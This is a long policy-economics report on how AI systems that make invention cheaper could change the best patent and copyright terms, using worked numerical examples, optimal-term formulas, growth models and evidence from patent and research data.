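# Intellectual property incentives when AI systems produce most new inventions and works

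## Why inventions and works get exclusive rights, and what AI changes

Intellectual property law gives people control over what they invent, write, compose or design. Its main tool is the exclusive right, a power to stop others from using an invention or copying a work for a set time. During that time the owner can charge more than a competitive market would allow, and that prospect gives people a reason to invent and create. The public pays higher prices for some years and gets more inventions and works in return. Lawmakers settled the terms of that trade when all ideas came from people and most were expensive to find. AI systems can now produce some ideas cheaply, so those terms may make the public pay more than is needed to encourage new inventions and works.

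The case for exclusive rights starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea, such as a recipe, and whoever devised it has little power to stop them. Economists call things with these properties public goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Cuntz, Fink and Stamm, 2024), a working paper from the United Nations' intellectual property agency, recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that invention therefore suffers from a built-in market failure. A firm that spends years developing a new engine has to recover the money through the engine's price. A rival that copies the engine doesn't have that expense and can sell for less, so a firm that expects to be copied may never start developing one.

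The gap between the cost of creating something and the cost of copying it varies by industry. A novel may take years to write and costs almost nothing to duplicate, which fits the usual summary that ideas are costly to create and cheap to copy. Inventions fit that summary less well. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) cites a 1981 survey by Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, which found that imitating an invention cost about two-thirds as much as developing the original. Imitators still saved about a third of the cost, and they knew beforehand that the invention worked.

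Three legal forms matter most here. A patent protects an invention, meaning a solution to a technical problem, and normally lasts up to 20 years from the day the inventor files the application. The inventor must show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person in the field, and must publish how it works. Rivals can learn from the publication at once, but they need permission to use the invention, even if they later invent it independently.

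Copyright protects original text, music, pictures, film and software. It arises automatically when the author creates the work. In most countries it lasts for the author's life plus at least 50 years, and in the United States and the European Union for life plus 70. It covers the particular expression, not the underlying idea, so a writer may set a detective story on a train but needs permission to reprint or translate someone else's.

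A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it confidential, with no fixed term. The owner can sue a thief or an employee who leaks it, but not a competitor who works it out independently.

Firms also protect themselves without relying on the law, by getting to market first or by building a brand and a service network. Surveys that Cuntz and colleagues review suggest that these methods, along with secrecy, often matter more to companies than patents. Getting to market first matters most in electronics, while patents matter most in the life sciences. A change in patent law would therefore affect a drug company much more than a phone maker.

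### What the public pays and what it gets

An example with made-up numbers shows the trade. A firm holds a patent on a water filter that costs $10 to make. Each year 9,000 households want one. A thousand of them would pay up to $100, another thousand up to $90, and so on down to the last thousand, who would pay up to $20. If the firm must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $60. At that price, 5,000 households buy a filter, and the firm makes $50 on each sale.

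The other 4,000 households don't buy the filter at the monopoly price, although each values it at more than the $10 it costs to make. Economists call the value lost this way deadweight loss. When the patent expires, other firms can make the same filter, and competition pushes the price down toward $10.

| Each year | Under the patent | After it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $10 |
| Households that buy | 5,000 | 9,000 |
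| Firm's profit | $250,000 | $0 |
| Buyers' gain (value above price) | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Deadweight loss | $100,000 | $0 |

Buyers gain $350,000 a year at expiry, but $250,000 of that is profit that previously went to the firm, so only $100,000 is new value. More important, the figures in both columns apply only if the filter exists. If the firm had expected rivals to copy the filter from the first day, it might never have built it, and then nobody would have gained anything.

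The promise of a patent encourages people to develop an invention. Once the invention exists, though, each further year of high prices looks like a pure loss, and governments are tempted to break the promise. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of the dispute over waiving patents on COVID-19 vaccines. A waiver would have widened access to products already invented, but some observers feared that it would weaken the incentive to develop vaccines for the next pandemic. Exclusive rights can also hinder later inventors who want to build on the protected product, a cost that the table leaves out.

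Suppose the filter cost $2 million to find and develop. At $250,000 a year, the firm needs eight years of protected sales to recover that money, leaving aside interest and the risk of failure. Economists calculate the best length for a patent by weighing the extra inventions a longer term encourages against the extra years of deadweight loss. The result depends heavily on what inventions cost, and AI changes that cost.

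### Three costs that AI may lower by different amounts

The $2 million in the example covers the invention cost, which is spent finding an idea that works in principle, and the development cost, which is spent testing, approving, making and marketing a product. A rival faces a copying cost. AI may lower all three, but there is no reason to expect it to lower them equally.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues call the distinction between creation and development crucial to understanding how AI affects intellectual property. People tinker in garages and write novels they never publish without thinking about exclusive rights, but hardly anyone runs a drug trial or films a movie that way. If rivals can freely copy the finished product, investors may not fund its development, whether a person or an AI came up with the idea.

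How much AI weakens the case for a long patent depends on how an invention's cost is split between finding the idea and developing it. Suppose that finding the idea for the water filter cost $200,000 of the $2 million and development cost the rest. If AI makes finding the idea 90% cheaper, the total falls only to $1.82 million. The firm still needs a little over seven years of protected sales, so the case for a long patent barely changes. If the idea instead cost $1.8 million and development $200,000, the same 90% saving would cut the total to $380,000. The firm would recover that in about a year and a half, which removes most of the case for a long patent.

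Cuntz and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment in which AI replaces human inventors entirely and the law gives its inventions no patents. If innovation consisted only of having ideas, with no equipment to buy and no product to develop, it would not suffer, because inventions would be free and need no incentive. But real innovation needs laboratories and long trials, and AI systems cost money to run. Cuntz and colleagues think total costs are unlikely to fall far enough to remove the incentive problem. They made that judgment in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since, but much of the cost of a clinical trial comes from treating patients and waiting to see what happens to them. Better ideas reduce that cost only indirectly, by sending fewer bad candidates to trial.

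The copying cost has the opposite effect from the other two. When imitation gets cheaper, a creator loses sales sooner and needs more protection to earn the same return. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from newspaper articles and then offers the same content in different words, drawing readers away from the newspaper that paid for the reporting. Something similar could happen with inventions if AI makes products easy to reverse-engineer, in which case the two-thirds figure from 1981 would be far too high.

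In the creative industries, the costs of producing and copying works have already fallen together once. Bringing an album to market used to cost roughly a million dollars. By the 2010s a musician could record on a phone and distribute through a streaming service for very little. Over the same years file sharing made copying nearly free, and music revenue fell sharply. In principle, works need less protection when they are cheaper to produce and more when they are easier to copy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report that the number of new books, songs, films and television programs then rose steeply. Cheaper production seems to have outweighed easier copying, but streaming subscriptions also restored some of the lost revenue, so the episode is not a clean test. It is also weak evidence about products with heavy development costs, such as drugs.

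### What AI could find by 2026

The clearest recent evidence concerns the first cost. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers had entered it in a US government contest to choose schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic, a company that trains AI models, published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and that using the model cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the effort of recovering a secret key from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer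 science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organizing the work.

The $100,000 paid for the use of a finished model and does not include the cost of training it, which someone also has to recover. It is still a small sum compared with two years of attention from specialists who had missed the flaw.

A second result from the same project shows that the work of checking an idea has fallen much less than the work of finding one. Mythos Preview also made the best known attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The model took about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it. When an idea can't be tested that way, confirming it can take more human time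 than finding it, and most commercial products still need most of their development after that.

Anthropic also announced in the same month that its model Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical question about systems of polynomial equations posed in 1939. These discoveries are real but unusual, because a proof or an attack on a cipher needs no factory or regulator's approval, and patent law generally excludes mathematical results as such. They show how far the cost of producing a hard idea can fall in fields where the idea is nearly the whole product.

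Opinion about technical inventions has shifted accordingly. In 2024, de Rassenfosse and colleagues noted that the drastic fall in creation costs applied mainly to creative works, since the evidence then suggested that technical ideas were getting more expensive to find. In *Patents after the Invention Machine* (2026), de Rassenfosse argued that AI disrupts the patent system mainly by cutting the cost of generating candidate inventions. These are still only candidates, and a list of promising molecules costs much less to produce than one approved medicine.

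### How much of invention AI does now

The premise of this report is that AI systems will eventually produce most new inventions. Nobody has shown that they already do in 2026, and no public measure of their share covers the whole economy.

The most direct figure comes from Google, whose general counsel, DeLaine Prado, wrote in *How the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office can help America* in September 2025 that 17% of the company's inventions over the past year had been made "with the help of AI". Google builds AI and probably uses it more than most firms do, so the figure for industry as a whole was likely lower at the time. The figure is also more than a year old, which is a long time given how fast AI is changing. The extent of AI's help can also vary widely. Cuntz and colleagues distinguish AI-assisted inventions, in which a person uses AI as a tool, from AI-generated ones, which a system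 makes with little or no human input. Google's 17% belongs to the first group, and DeLaine Prado insists in the same article that AI is "a tool, not an inventor".

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026), a count for the research group Epoch AI, shows that 25% of the math papers posted online in August 2026, before journal review, disclosed AI use, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures are far from showing that AI produces most results, but a sixfold rise in disclosure within four months is reason to take that possibility seriously.

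AI patent statistics count patents on AI technology, whether people or AI systems invented it. They don't measure how many drugs or batteries AI helped to design. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, a Stanford University center that studies China's economy, reports that AI patents made up about 20% to 21% of all patents in both China and the United States by 2023. China granted 183,302 of them that year and the United States 48,197.

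*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) used company records of when firms installed AI products and found that adopters later patented more than firms that had not adopted. Other inventors also cited the adopters' later patents more often, which is evidence that AI does more than help firms file more paperwork. The comparison suggests that AI raises inventive output, but it doesn't show which of the extra patents owe anything to AI, or how much.

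Better numbers may be slow to arrive. Cuntz and colleagues point out that an AI-assisted invention usually carries no trace of the tool, since a person could have reached the same result with more effort. Applicants also have a legal reason to keep quiet about AI. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) notes that most countries accept only humans as inventors, so an applicant who gives AI too much of the credit may put the patent at risk. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warned in 2024 that such rules could lead everyone to pretend that AI plays little or no part, leaving policymakers without the information they need to write better ones.

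## How the best patent length is calculated, and what cheaper invention does to it

The water filter in the earlier example needed eight years of protected sales to pay back its $2 million. Those eight years are its break-even term, the shortest term at which an invention's expected profits cover its costs. Each possible invention has its own break-even term, but patent law offers nearly all inventions the same 20 years. The filter's owner therefore gets 12 years more than the project needed, while an invention that needs 25 years never gets made. Lengthening the term adds a few expensive inventions, but the public also pays higher prices for longer on all the cheaper ones that would have been made anyway.

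The economist William Nordhaus worked out how to balance the two in his 1969 book, *Invention, Growth, and Welfare*. *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (Scherer, 2015) describes his original model, in which a single firm does research to lower its own production costs and spends more on it when patents last longer. Scherer notes that only about a fourth of American industrial research had that aim, and that the rest went into new or better products. *Patents and Research Investments* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2016) rebuilt the model to fit products, with a firm that chooses which projects to pursue from a list.

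### What the firm decides and what the public pays

Each project on the list has a cost, a chance of success, a yearly profit under a patent and a useful life, after which the product is obsolete. The firm goes ahead if

*success probability × protected years × yearly profit ≥ cost*

A product's protected years are its patent term or its useful life, whichever is shorter, because a patent on an obsolete product earns nothing. The break-even term is the cost divided by the yearly profit and by the probability of success. For the filter, that was eight years, assuming certain success. With an even chance of success, the firm would need 16 years. With one chance in three, it would need 24, so it would not start the project under a 20-year patent.

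AI can therefore make an invention worth attempting by raising its chance of success as well as by lowering its cost. Doubling that chance halves the break-even term, just as halving the cost does.

Budish and colleagues simplify the arithmetic by assuming that the firm pays the whole cost at the start, that research takes no time and that profit drops to zero when the patent expires. They also assume that each invention's yearly profit and value grow at the interest rate, so that the fifteenth year of sales is worth as much today as the first. None of these assumptions holds for real projects, but the trade-off does not depend on them.

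Suppose the government is considering an eleventh year of patent protection. Eighty inventions, identical to the filter except in cost, break even within ten years, and each will be useful for 40 years. The filter's deadweight loss was $100,000 a year, so the extra year would cost the public $8 million across the 80 inventions, all of which firms would have made anyway.

Now suppose the eleventh year leads to one more invention, which needs exactly 11 years of patent protection to break even. At competitive prices it would be worth $18 million to the public over its life (40 years at $450,000 a year). Subtracting 11 years of deadweight loss ($1.1 million) and the cost of creating it ($2.75 million) leaves about $14 million, so this one extra invention is enough to justify the longer term.

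If AI makes creation cheap enough that 500 inventions break even within ten years, the eleventh year of protection costs $50 million in deadweight loss and must produce four extra inventions to justify that loss. Cheaper creation therefore raises the public cost of a longer term, but it may also increase the number of inventions that one more year would make profitable. Whether the best term becomes longer or shorter depends on how many such inventions there are.

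Budish and colleagues conclude from the same reasoning that longer patents make sense where a longer term would prompt much more research, or where the additional inventions would be especially valuable to the public. Shorter patents make sense where firms would do much of the research anyway, or where monopoly prices shut out many buyers. They suggest that research on preventing disease might deserve longer patents than research on treating it, if firms capture a smaller share of the value of prevention.

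### The condition for the best term

Suppose every invention succeeds and inventions differ only in cost. Each one is useful for *T* years and is worth *v* a year to the public at competitive prices. While the patent lasts, the owner earns a profit of *π* a year and the public suffers a deadweight loss of *D* a year.

Let *x* be an invention's break-even term. Let *F(t)* be the number of inventions with a break-even term of *t* years or less, which are the ones firms make when patents last *t* years. Let *f(t)* be the number that one more year would add.

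An invention that only just breaks even at a term of *t* years costs *tπ* to create, since that is all its owner earns. The public gets *Tv* from it over its life, less *tD* in deadweight loss and less the cost. What remains is *Tv − t(D + π)*. One more year of protection adds *f(t)* inventions of that net value, and it adds a deadweight loss of *D* on each of the *F(t)* inventions that firms were making already. At the best term the gain and the loss are equal, so

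*f(t) / F(t) = D / (Tv − t(D + π))*

The left side is the percentage increase in inventions that one more year of patent term would bring. The right side is the smallest increase that would justify the extra year.

Suppose *v* is 1, *π* is 0.5, *D* is 0.25 and *T* is 40. The first three values come from a straight-line demand curve, the simplest kind, where a monopolist takes half of a product's potential value as profit, buyers keep a quarter and a quarter is lost. At a term of 20 years, the right side is 0.25 divided by 25, or 1%, so extending the patent by a year would be worthwhile if it brought at least 1% more inventions.

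Nobody knows whether patents meet even this seemingly low standard. Budish and colleagues concluded that almost half a century of work had produced "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on the response. Newer studies are also hard to interpret. Bertolotti (2025), in *Patent Term, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities*, found that before a 1995 change in US patent terms took effect, research sped up more in fields where patents were more likely to get shorter.

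If AI cuts the cost of every invention by the same percentage, *v*, *π*, *D* and *T* stay the same, so the right side of the formula doesn't change. The best patent term then changes only if the cost cut changes the response on the left side. That response depends on the pool of possible inventions, particularly on how many costly ideas it contains that nobody could afford before.

### A limited pool and an open-ended one

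Two pools with opposite properties show how much depends on this. Both are illustrations calculated from the model with the numbers above, not estimates of real industries.

In the limited pool, break-even patent terms are spread evenly from 0 to 20 years, so each added year up to the twentieth yields the same number of new inventions. Even the twentieth year yields inventions worth about five times the deadweight loss it adds. A twenty-first year would yield none, so the best term is 20 years. If AI then makes every invention 90% cheaper, the break-even terms range from 0 to 2 years, and the best term falls to 2 years because that is long enough to yield every invention in the pool.

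In the open-ended pool there are always more ideas at a higher cost, though they get sparser. The number of inventions with a break-even term up to *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 0.25, each doubling of the term brings about 19% more inventions. The response *f(t)/F(t)* is then simply *a/t*, and solving the condition for *t* gives

*t = aTv / (D + a(D + π))*

With the same numbers as before, that is 10 divided by 0.4375, or about 23 years.

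Cutting the cost of invention by 90% does not change the best patent length calculated above. An idea that used to need 200 years of protection now needs 20, so it replaces the old marginal inventions, those only just worth developing, which are now cheaper. With the same patent length, the number of inventions rises by 78%. But marginal inventions make up the same share of the total as before, and a longer or shorter patent would still do more harm than good.

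This result doesn't require an endless pool of possible inventions. After a 90% cut in costs, the pool only has to continue in the same way up to ten times the old cost limit. After a 99% cut, it would have to continue up to a hundred times that limit, which is a much stronger assumption. If the supply thins out within that range, the best term falls part of the way. For example, if *a* is 0.1 near the new margin, the formula gives about 12 years.

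In both pools, AI is assumed to cut all costs by the same percentage, which is unlikely when development makes up most of the cost of some inventions. Suppose that in the limited pool AI cuts costs by 90% for four inventions in five, while the remaining fifth keep their old costs, spread evenly over the old range. The best single term stays at 20 years, because each unaffected invention is worth so much over 40 years that keeping the long term is worthwhile. If only one invention in ten kept its old cost, the best term would be 2 years, and the public would be better off giving up most of the expensive ones.

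| Illustration | Best term before AI | Best term after AI | Inventions made at the best term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited pool, every cost falls 90% | 20 years | 2 years | No change |
| Limited pool, costs fall 90% for four in five | 20 years | 20 years | No change |
| Open-ended pool, every cost falls 90% | About 23 years | About 23 years | Up 78% |

Cheaper creation calls for shorter patents when AI makes the existing stock of ideas cheap and few ideas lie beyond it, but not always. De Rassenfosse has something like this limited pool in mind when he warns that patents may become windfalls, paying owners for inventions "that would have emerged absent legal protection". He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals, where bringing an idea to market remains expensive. The second row of the table shows how much that exception can matter if the law must set one term for everyone.

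### What it costs to choose wrongly

A government that sees AI making inventions cheaper won't know which pool it is dealing with, so it can make two opposite mistakes. The same illustrations give a rough idea of how large the loss from each would be.

Suppose the pool of possible inventions is limited, every cost falls by 90%, and the government leaves the patent term at 20 years when 2 would be enough. Every invention in the pool still gets made, but deadweight loss continues for 18 unnecessary years, and the total value of the inventions to society ends up about 12% lower than it could have been. Buyers lose more, about 35% of what they could have gained, because they also pay monopoly profits for those 18 years.

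If the pool is open-ended and the government cuts the term from 23 years to 2, firms make 46% fewer inventions and the total value to society falls by a third. On that measure, cutting the term too far is the worse mistake.

The total counts a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar that buyers save, as is usual in this literature. In the open-ended pool, buyers alone would lose only about 8% from the drastic cut, because they would get the remaining inventions at competitive prices much sooner. The best term for buyers alone would be about 11 years.

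Small errors in the patent term hardly matter. In the open-ended pool, any term between 15 and 32 years achieves at least 97% of the best possible total, so the choice between 18 and 20 years isn't worth much debate. Scherer made a related criticism of Nordhaus, arguing that the search for a single best point drew attention away from the many other outcomes that would leave both firms and the public better off. The choice of term matters when AI moves the best term a long way.

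### Whether costly ideas remain

Boldrin and Levine (2006), in *Growth and Intellectual Property*, proved a general version of the result about the two pools. They have argued elsewhere that patents don't generally benefit society, but here they studied how protection should change as markets grow, using a standard model in which patents do some good. In their model, someone creates an idea if the size of the market, multiplied by the share of the idea's value that the law protects and by the idea's return, at least covers its creators' wages. Doubling the market has the same effect on that test as halving the cost of creation, so the theorem also applies when AI makes creation cheaper.

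In the theorem, the best level of protection depends on how much revenue, in percentage terms, newly profitable ideas add when the bar for profitability drops by 1%. If that percentage shrinks as the bar gets lower, the best level of protection falls. If it stays constant, the best level stays the same, as in the open-ended pool. If it grows, protection should become stronger, and cheaper creation would be a reason for longer patents, because AI would have brought firms close to a particularly rich supply of ideas.

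To find out which case applies, Boldrin and Levine used estimates of patent values in four German industries, which the economist Jean Lanjouw had calculated in 1993 from owners' decisions to keep paying renewal fees. Among the least valuable computer patents, lowering the bar by 1% would add 0.22% to total revenue, compared with 0.74% one step higher in the range. For drugs the figures were 0.14% and 0.53%. The gain shrinks as the bar drops, which supports weaker protection. Boldrin and Levine put the best patent term at about ten years. The published version, *Market Size and Intellectual Property Protection* (2009), repeated the advice to reduce protection as markets grow.

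Boldrin and Levine also offered a rule of thumb that a market 10% larger calls for about 2.5% less protection. A 90% cost cut is equivalent to a tenfold larger market, so if the rule holds at every step, protection should fall by about 44%. That is a big reduction, but much smaller than the 90% cut in the limited pool. They apply the rule more aggressively to recorded music. They estimate that the market had grown tenfold and the cost of making a record had fallen to a fifth, and conclude that the best copyright term should have dropped by a factor of about twelve. Compounding their rule over that combined fifty-fold change reduces protection by a factor of only about 2.7.

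This is the best available attempt to measure the shape of the pool, but its reliance on patent records is a serious weakness here. Those records omit the ideas that firms rejected as too expensive, which are the ones AI might let them afford. Boldrin and Levine also had to assume that all inventions in an industry cost the same, so their data describe differences in revenue, not cost. Their estimate of the best term depends heavily on its assumptions, rising from ten years to 46 with a low interest rate and the highest plausible response.

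Their evidence on research spending was less clear than their evidence on patent values. Research by American industry and universities grew from 0.9% of national output in 1963 to 2.0% in 2002. That was faster than they would expect if worthwhile ideas were becoming scarcer, and they accepted that they couldn't use this measure to rule out the cases in which protection should stay the same or increase.

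A larger body of work examines how the research effort needed to produce new ideas has changed over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of researchers with the progress they made across a range of industries, products and firms. The number of researchers rose substantially, while the progress each one made fell sharply. The paper's best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

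If that is right, AI first has to make up for a long rise in research costs. Even if AI did the same chip research at a tenth of the price, each doubling would still cost at least 1.8 times what it did in the early 1970s, leaving aside changes in wages. The finding also fits poorly with the idea of the limited pool, because chip companies kept finding improvements as the cost of each one rose, instead of running out at some fixed cost.

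Economists have since disputed the finding itself, because growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, sets out the usual inference that if research effort rises and growth doesn't, researchers must be getting less productive. Inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged.

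Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested that possibility by following firms' research, patents and productivity separately. Patents per unit of research went up. Firms whose patenting grew faster also saw faster growth in output per worker, and that link stayed fairly steady over four decades. The part of firms' growth that patents didn't explain declined. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

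Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas. Boldrin and Levine point out that patents became much easier to get and enforce in the United States after 1980, partly because Congress created a special court for patent cases in 1982. Some of the increase that Fort and colleagues found may therefore reflect easier patenting rather than easier invention. Fort and colleagues' measure of how patents respond to research effort is more useful here. They found that a 1% increase in research raised patents by about the same percentage as it used to, or by more. That fits an open-ended pool of ideas, because the gain would shrink toward zero if the pool were close to exhaustion.

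Bloom and colleagues and Fort and colleagues disagree about what an idea costs, but neither team found that the supply of ideas was running out. On this evidence, a sudden drop to a 2-year term looks hard to justify for inventions in general. The HAWK attack is a small piece of evidence for the same conclusion, since at least one valuable idea lay just beyond what expert reviewers had found. However, all the economic data come from periods when costs changed gradually. A cost cut of 90% or 99% within a few years would be far outside the range anyone has measured, and the supply of ideas could be quite different under those conditions.

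### What growth models add

Nordhaus looked at each invention by itself. Growth models put the patent system inside a whole economy, where today's inventions make tomorrow's easier and money spent on research comes out of consumption or other investment. Using an early growth model in 1985, Kenneth Judd found that patents lasting forever could be ideal, but in several later models the best term is finite.

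Lin and Shampine (2015), in *Finite-length Patents and Functional Differential Equations*, show how one model can give both answers. In their economy a patent can lose its value early, either because an imitator undercuts the product or because a better one replaces it. They matched the model to the US economy in two ways. When inventions help later inventors a great deal and replacement is rare, the best term has no limit. When inventions help less and replacement is more common, it is about 23 years. (The match with the 23 years in the open-ended pool is a coincidence.)

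Neither patent term would make people much better off than the existing 20 years. Moving to the ideal term would leave them slightly worse off if the calculation includes the transition, during which households save more and the stock of ordinary capital shrinks. Lin and Shampine conclude that fine-tuning the patent term may not be worthwhile. But they tested only longer terms, and they kept research costs at their existing level.

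Shortening the patent term may have larger effects than lengthening it. *Effects of Patent Length on R&D*, which also fits a model to American data, finds that extending patents beyond 20 years hardly increases research, but shortening them significantly reduces both research and consumption. This is because profits from a typical patent shrink over time, so most of the reward comes in the early years and little is left to protect by the twentieth.

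AI could also shorten the best term by making products replace each other faster, even if costly ideas never run out. In the formula for the open-ended pool, the best term is proportional to the useful life *T*. If AI produced better products so quickly that an invention stayed useful for 10 years instead of 40, the best term would fall from about 23 years to just under 6. This probably overstates the effect, because the formula assumes an invention's value ends when a better product arrives, while the new product usually retains some of that value.

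Iwaisako (2025), in *Welfare-maximizing patent length in a dynamic general equilibrium model*, also considers how closely competing products substitute for each other. The more easily buyers can switch from one good to another, the more a monopoly price distorts what they buy and the less a longer patent encourages research. Both effects shorten the best patent term, as do broader patents. The result still holds when Iwaisako lets earlier research help later research and accounts for the transition from one term to another. If AI allowed companies to fill every market with close substitutes, the best term in the model would be shorter, whatever happened to the cost of ideas.

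Chor and Lai (2026), in *Optimal Combination of Patent Instruments in a Cumulative-Innovation Growth Model*, choose the best patent length together with how much imitation a patent blocks and how large an improvement must be to qualify for one.

No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to calculate the best patent term for an economy in which AI does much of the inventing. *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output* (Döttling, Emery and Zhao, 2026) comes close, but it deals with protection for what AI produces, not how many years that protection should last.

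*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) doesn't address patent length either, but it bears on whether firms would pursue costly ideas at all. Research firms in its model invent by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. In a simulation where AI gets relatively cheaper as knowledge accumulates, firms combine ideas that are closer together than they would if AI's relative price stayed constant. More firms also enter because research costs less. If real companies behave this way, the patent office could receive mostly cheap inventions that firms would have made under a much shorter term, even if the pool of ideas is open-ended.

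## Which investments still need exclusivity when invention is cheap

The water filter example showed that cheaper ideas matter much less when development makes up most of the cost. The same reasoning applies to drugs and software, here with made-up numbers. A drug costs 100 to invent and 400 to develop, and earns 50 a year under patent (in, say, millions of dollars). A piece of software costs 9 to invent and 1 to develop, and earns 1 a year. Both break even after 10 years of protected sales. If AI cuts invention costs by 90% and leaves development costs alone, the software breaks even after 1.9 years. The drug still needs 8.2 years, and would need 8 even if invention cost nothing.

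The difference grows when development takes a long time. A patent's 20 years start at filing, and Budish and colleagues note that drug companies almost always file before clinical trials begin. If trials and approval take ten years, the drug's owner has ten years of protected sales left, ignoring the extensions that some countries grant for such delays. Before AI, the drug needed all ten years to break even. Now that the idea costs less, it still needs 8.2. Shortening patents from 20 years to 18 would therefore make the drug lose money. The software would break even under a three-year patent if it went on sale a year after filing.

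### Windfalls, and the costs that copiers avoid

De Rassenfosse thinks the windfalls he warns of are the main problem, and that much of the debate about AI and patents misses it by focusing on whether a machine can legally be an inventor. In the software example, 19 years of protected sales earned about twice what the product cost before AI, and earn ten times the cost afterwards. Buyers pay the same high prices for the same 19 years, although the owner now needs only about two of them to recover the cost.

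De Rassenfosse therefore asks whether society should use patents to encourage AI-generated inventions at all. He makes an exception for industries where development is expensive, and the drug in the example fits it. Its ten years of sales earn 500 against costs of 410, which leaves a modest margin before interest.

Whether a high development cost justifies an exclusive right also depends on how much of that cost a copier avoids. Some of the development costs listed in *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023), such as scaling up production and distribution, fall on copiers too. A company that copies a drug needs its own factory and distributors, so even competitive prices have to cover those costs. If 100 of the drug's 400 went on a factory that every rival would also have to build, the patent would need to protect roughly 310 of the remaining 410.

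Clinical trials are the extreme case. They are expensive, and they produce information about whether a drug is safe and effective. Competitors can profit from that information without repeating the trials, unless the law separately stops them from relying on the data. By contrast, a software firm's spending on servers and customer support mostly benefits the firm itself.

### Whether anyone would develop an invention that nobody owned

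Cheap AI inventions may go unused if they are left unpatented, even though that would be the simplest policy and would let everyone use them. A 2022 slide deck by de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, also called *AI-Generated Inventions*, tests this policy with a thought experiment. A machine produces inventions at no cost but can't bring them to market, and every invention goes into the public domain. Any company may develop one, but each may prefer to wait for another to pay for the development and then copy the result. If every company waits, the invention goes unused.

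One argument for patents is that a company will invest in an invention only if something makes it scarce, and a patent does that. The comparison is with air, which nobody can normally sell because everyone already has it. A Swiss company does sell canned mountain air, but only because clean air is scarce where some of its customers live.

The argument depends on development being expensive. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman accept that it fails for an invention that companies can put straight into their products. Competing firms would adopt it at once, and consumers would get the whole benefit. A better sorting algorithm might be such an invention, but a promising molecule still needs expensive development.

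Some evidence on exclusivity comes from American research policy before 1980. The US government used to keep the title to inventions it had paid for, and it offered companies only non-exclusive licenses, which let a company use an invention but not keep rivals out. According to a government report, companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents held by federal agencies. Where the government had let companies keep title, the figure was 25–30%. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then let universities and public research organizations patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively. University patenting and licensing revenue rose afterwards.

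The two groups of patents were different to begin with, so the gap between 5% and 25–30% may not reflect a large effect of ownership. Companies had most reason to keep title to the inventions they expected to sell. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996 that many of the 28,000 patents came from defense research whose contractors could have kept title but chose not to. An agency that mostly receives inventions companies have turned down will license few of them, whatever kind of license it offers.

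Selection of this kind could produce the whole gap. In a made-up example, suppose that 88 of 1,000 inventions have a market, that each of those finds a user whoever owns it, and that companies are fairly good at guessing which ones they are. The companies keep title to 200 inventions, of which 56 have a market, and leave the government with 800, of which 32 do. Then 28% of the companies' patents find users and only 4% of the government's do, even though ownership made no difference. Ownership probably does have some effect, but comparing the two rates can't show how large it is.

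The figures also measure use poorly. A company that doesn't expect the government to sue can use a patented invention without a license, and a technique that a university publishes and a whole industry adopts for free earns no licensing revenue. University patenting might also have grown without the act, because US patents became much easier to get in the same decade.

Exclusive rights also leave many inventions unused. Klein (2024), in *Patent policy, invention and innovation in the theory of Schumpeterian growth*, cites several studies in which 40–60% of patented inventions were never brought to market. Some owners want a patent only to block a competitor or collect fees, but others had meant to sell a product. In one sample of US patents whose inventors called a commercial motive "very important", 40% had not reached the market when the researchers checked.

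Klein blames part of this on how early an inventor can get a patent. US law doesn't require a working prototype or proof that the invention will work. In his model, a firm learns what an invention would cost to develop, then decides separately whether to patent it and whether to sell it. The firm develops the cheapest inventions, patents the middle group without developing them, and drops the most expensive. It can still earn money from the middle group by charging other companies whose products fall under those patents.

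Klein then models a requirement that inventors complete more of the development before they can get a patent. This raises the cost of getting a patent, so firms invent less, but it also leaves them less to pay between the patent and the finished product. In the model fitted to American data, the second effect is larger, and both growth and living standards improve. Klein was not writing about AI, but if AI made ideas abundant, the main drawback of his reform, fewer inventions, would matter less.

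The unused-invention argument is therefore strong for products like drugs, and it rests more on the economics of copying than on the Bayh-Dole numbers. It is weaker when the company that runs the AI also develops the product. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman acknowledge that such a company already has the idea and can sometimes keep it secret until launch, but they expect AI to shift invention toward specialists that sell their inventions to manufacturers. Companies already trade about 12–16% of US patents at some point.

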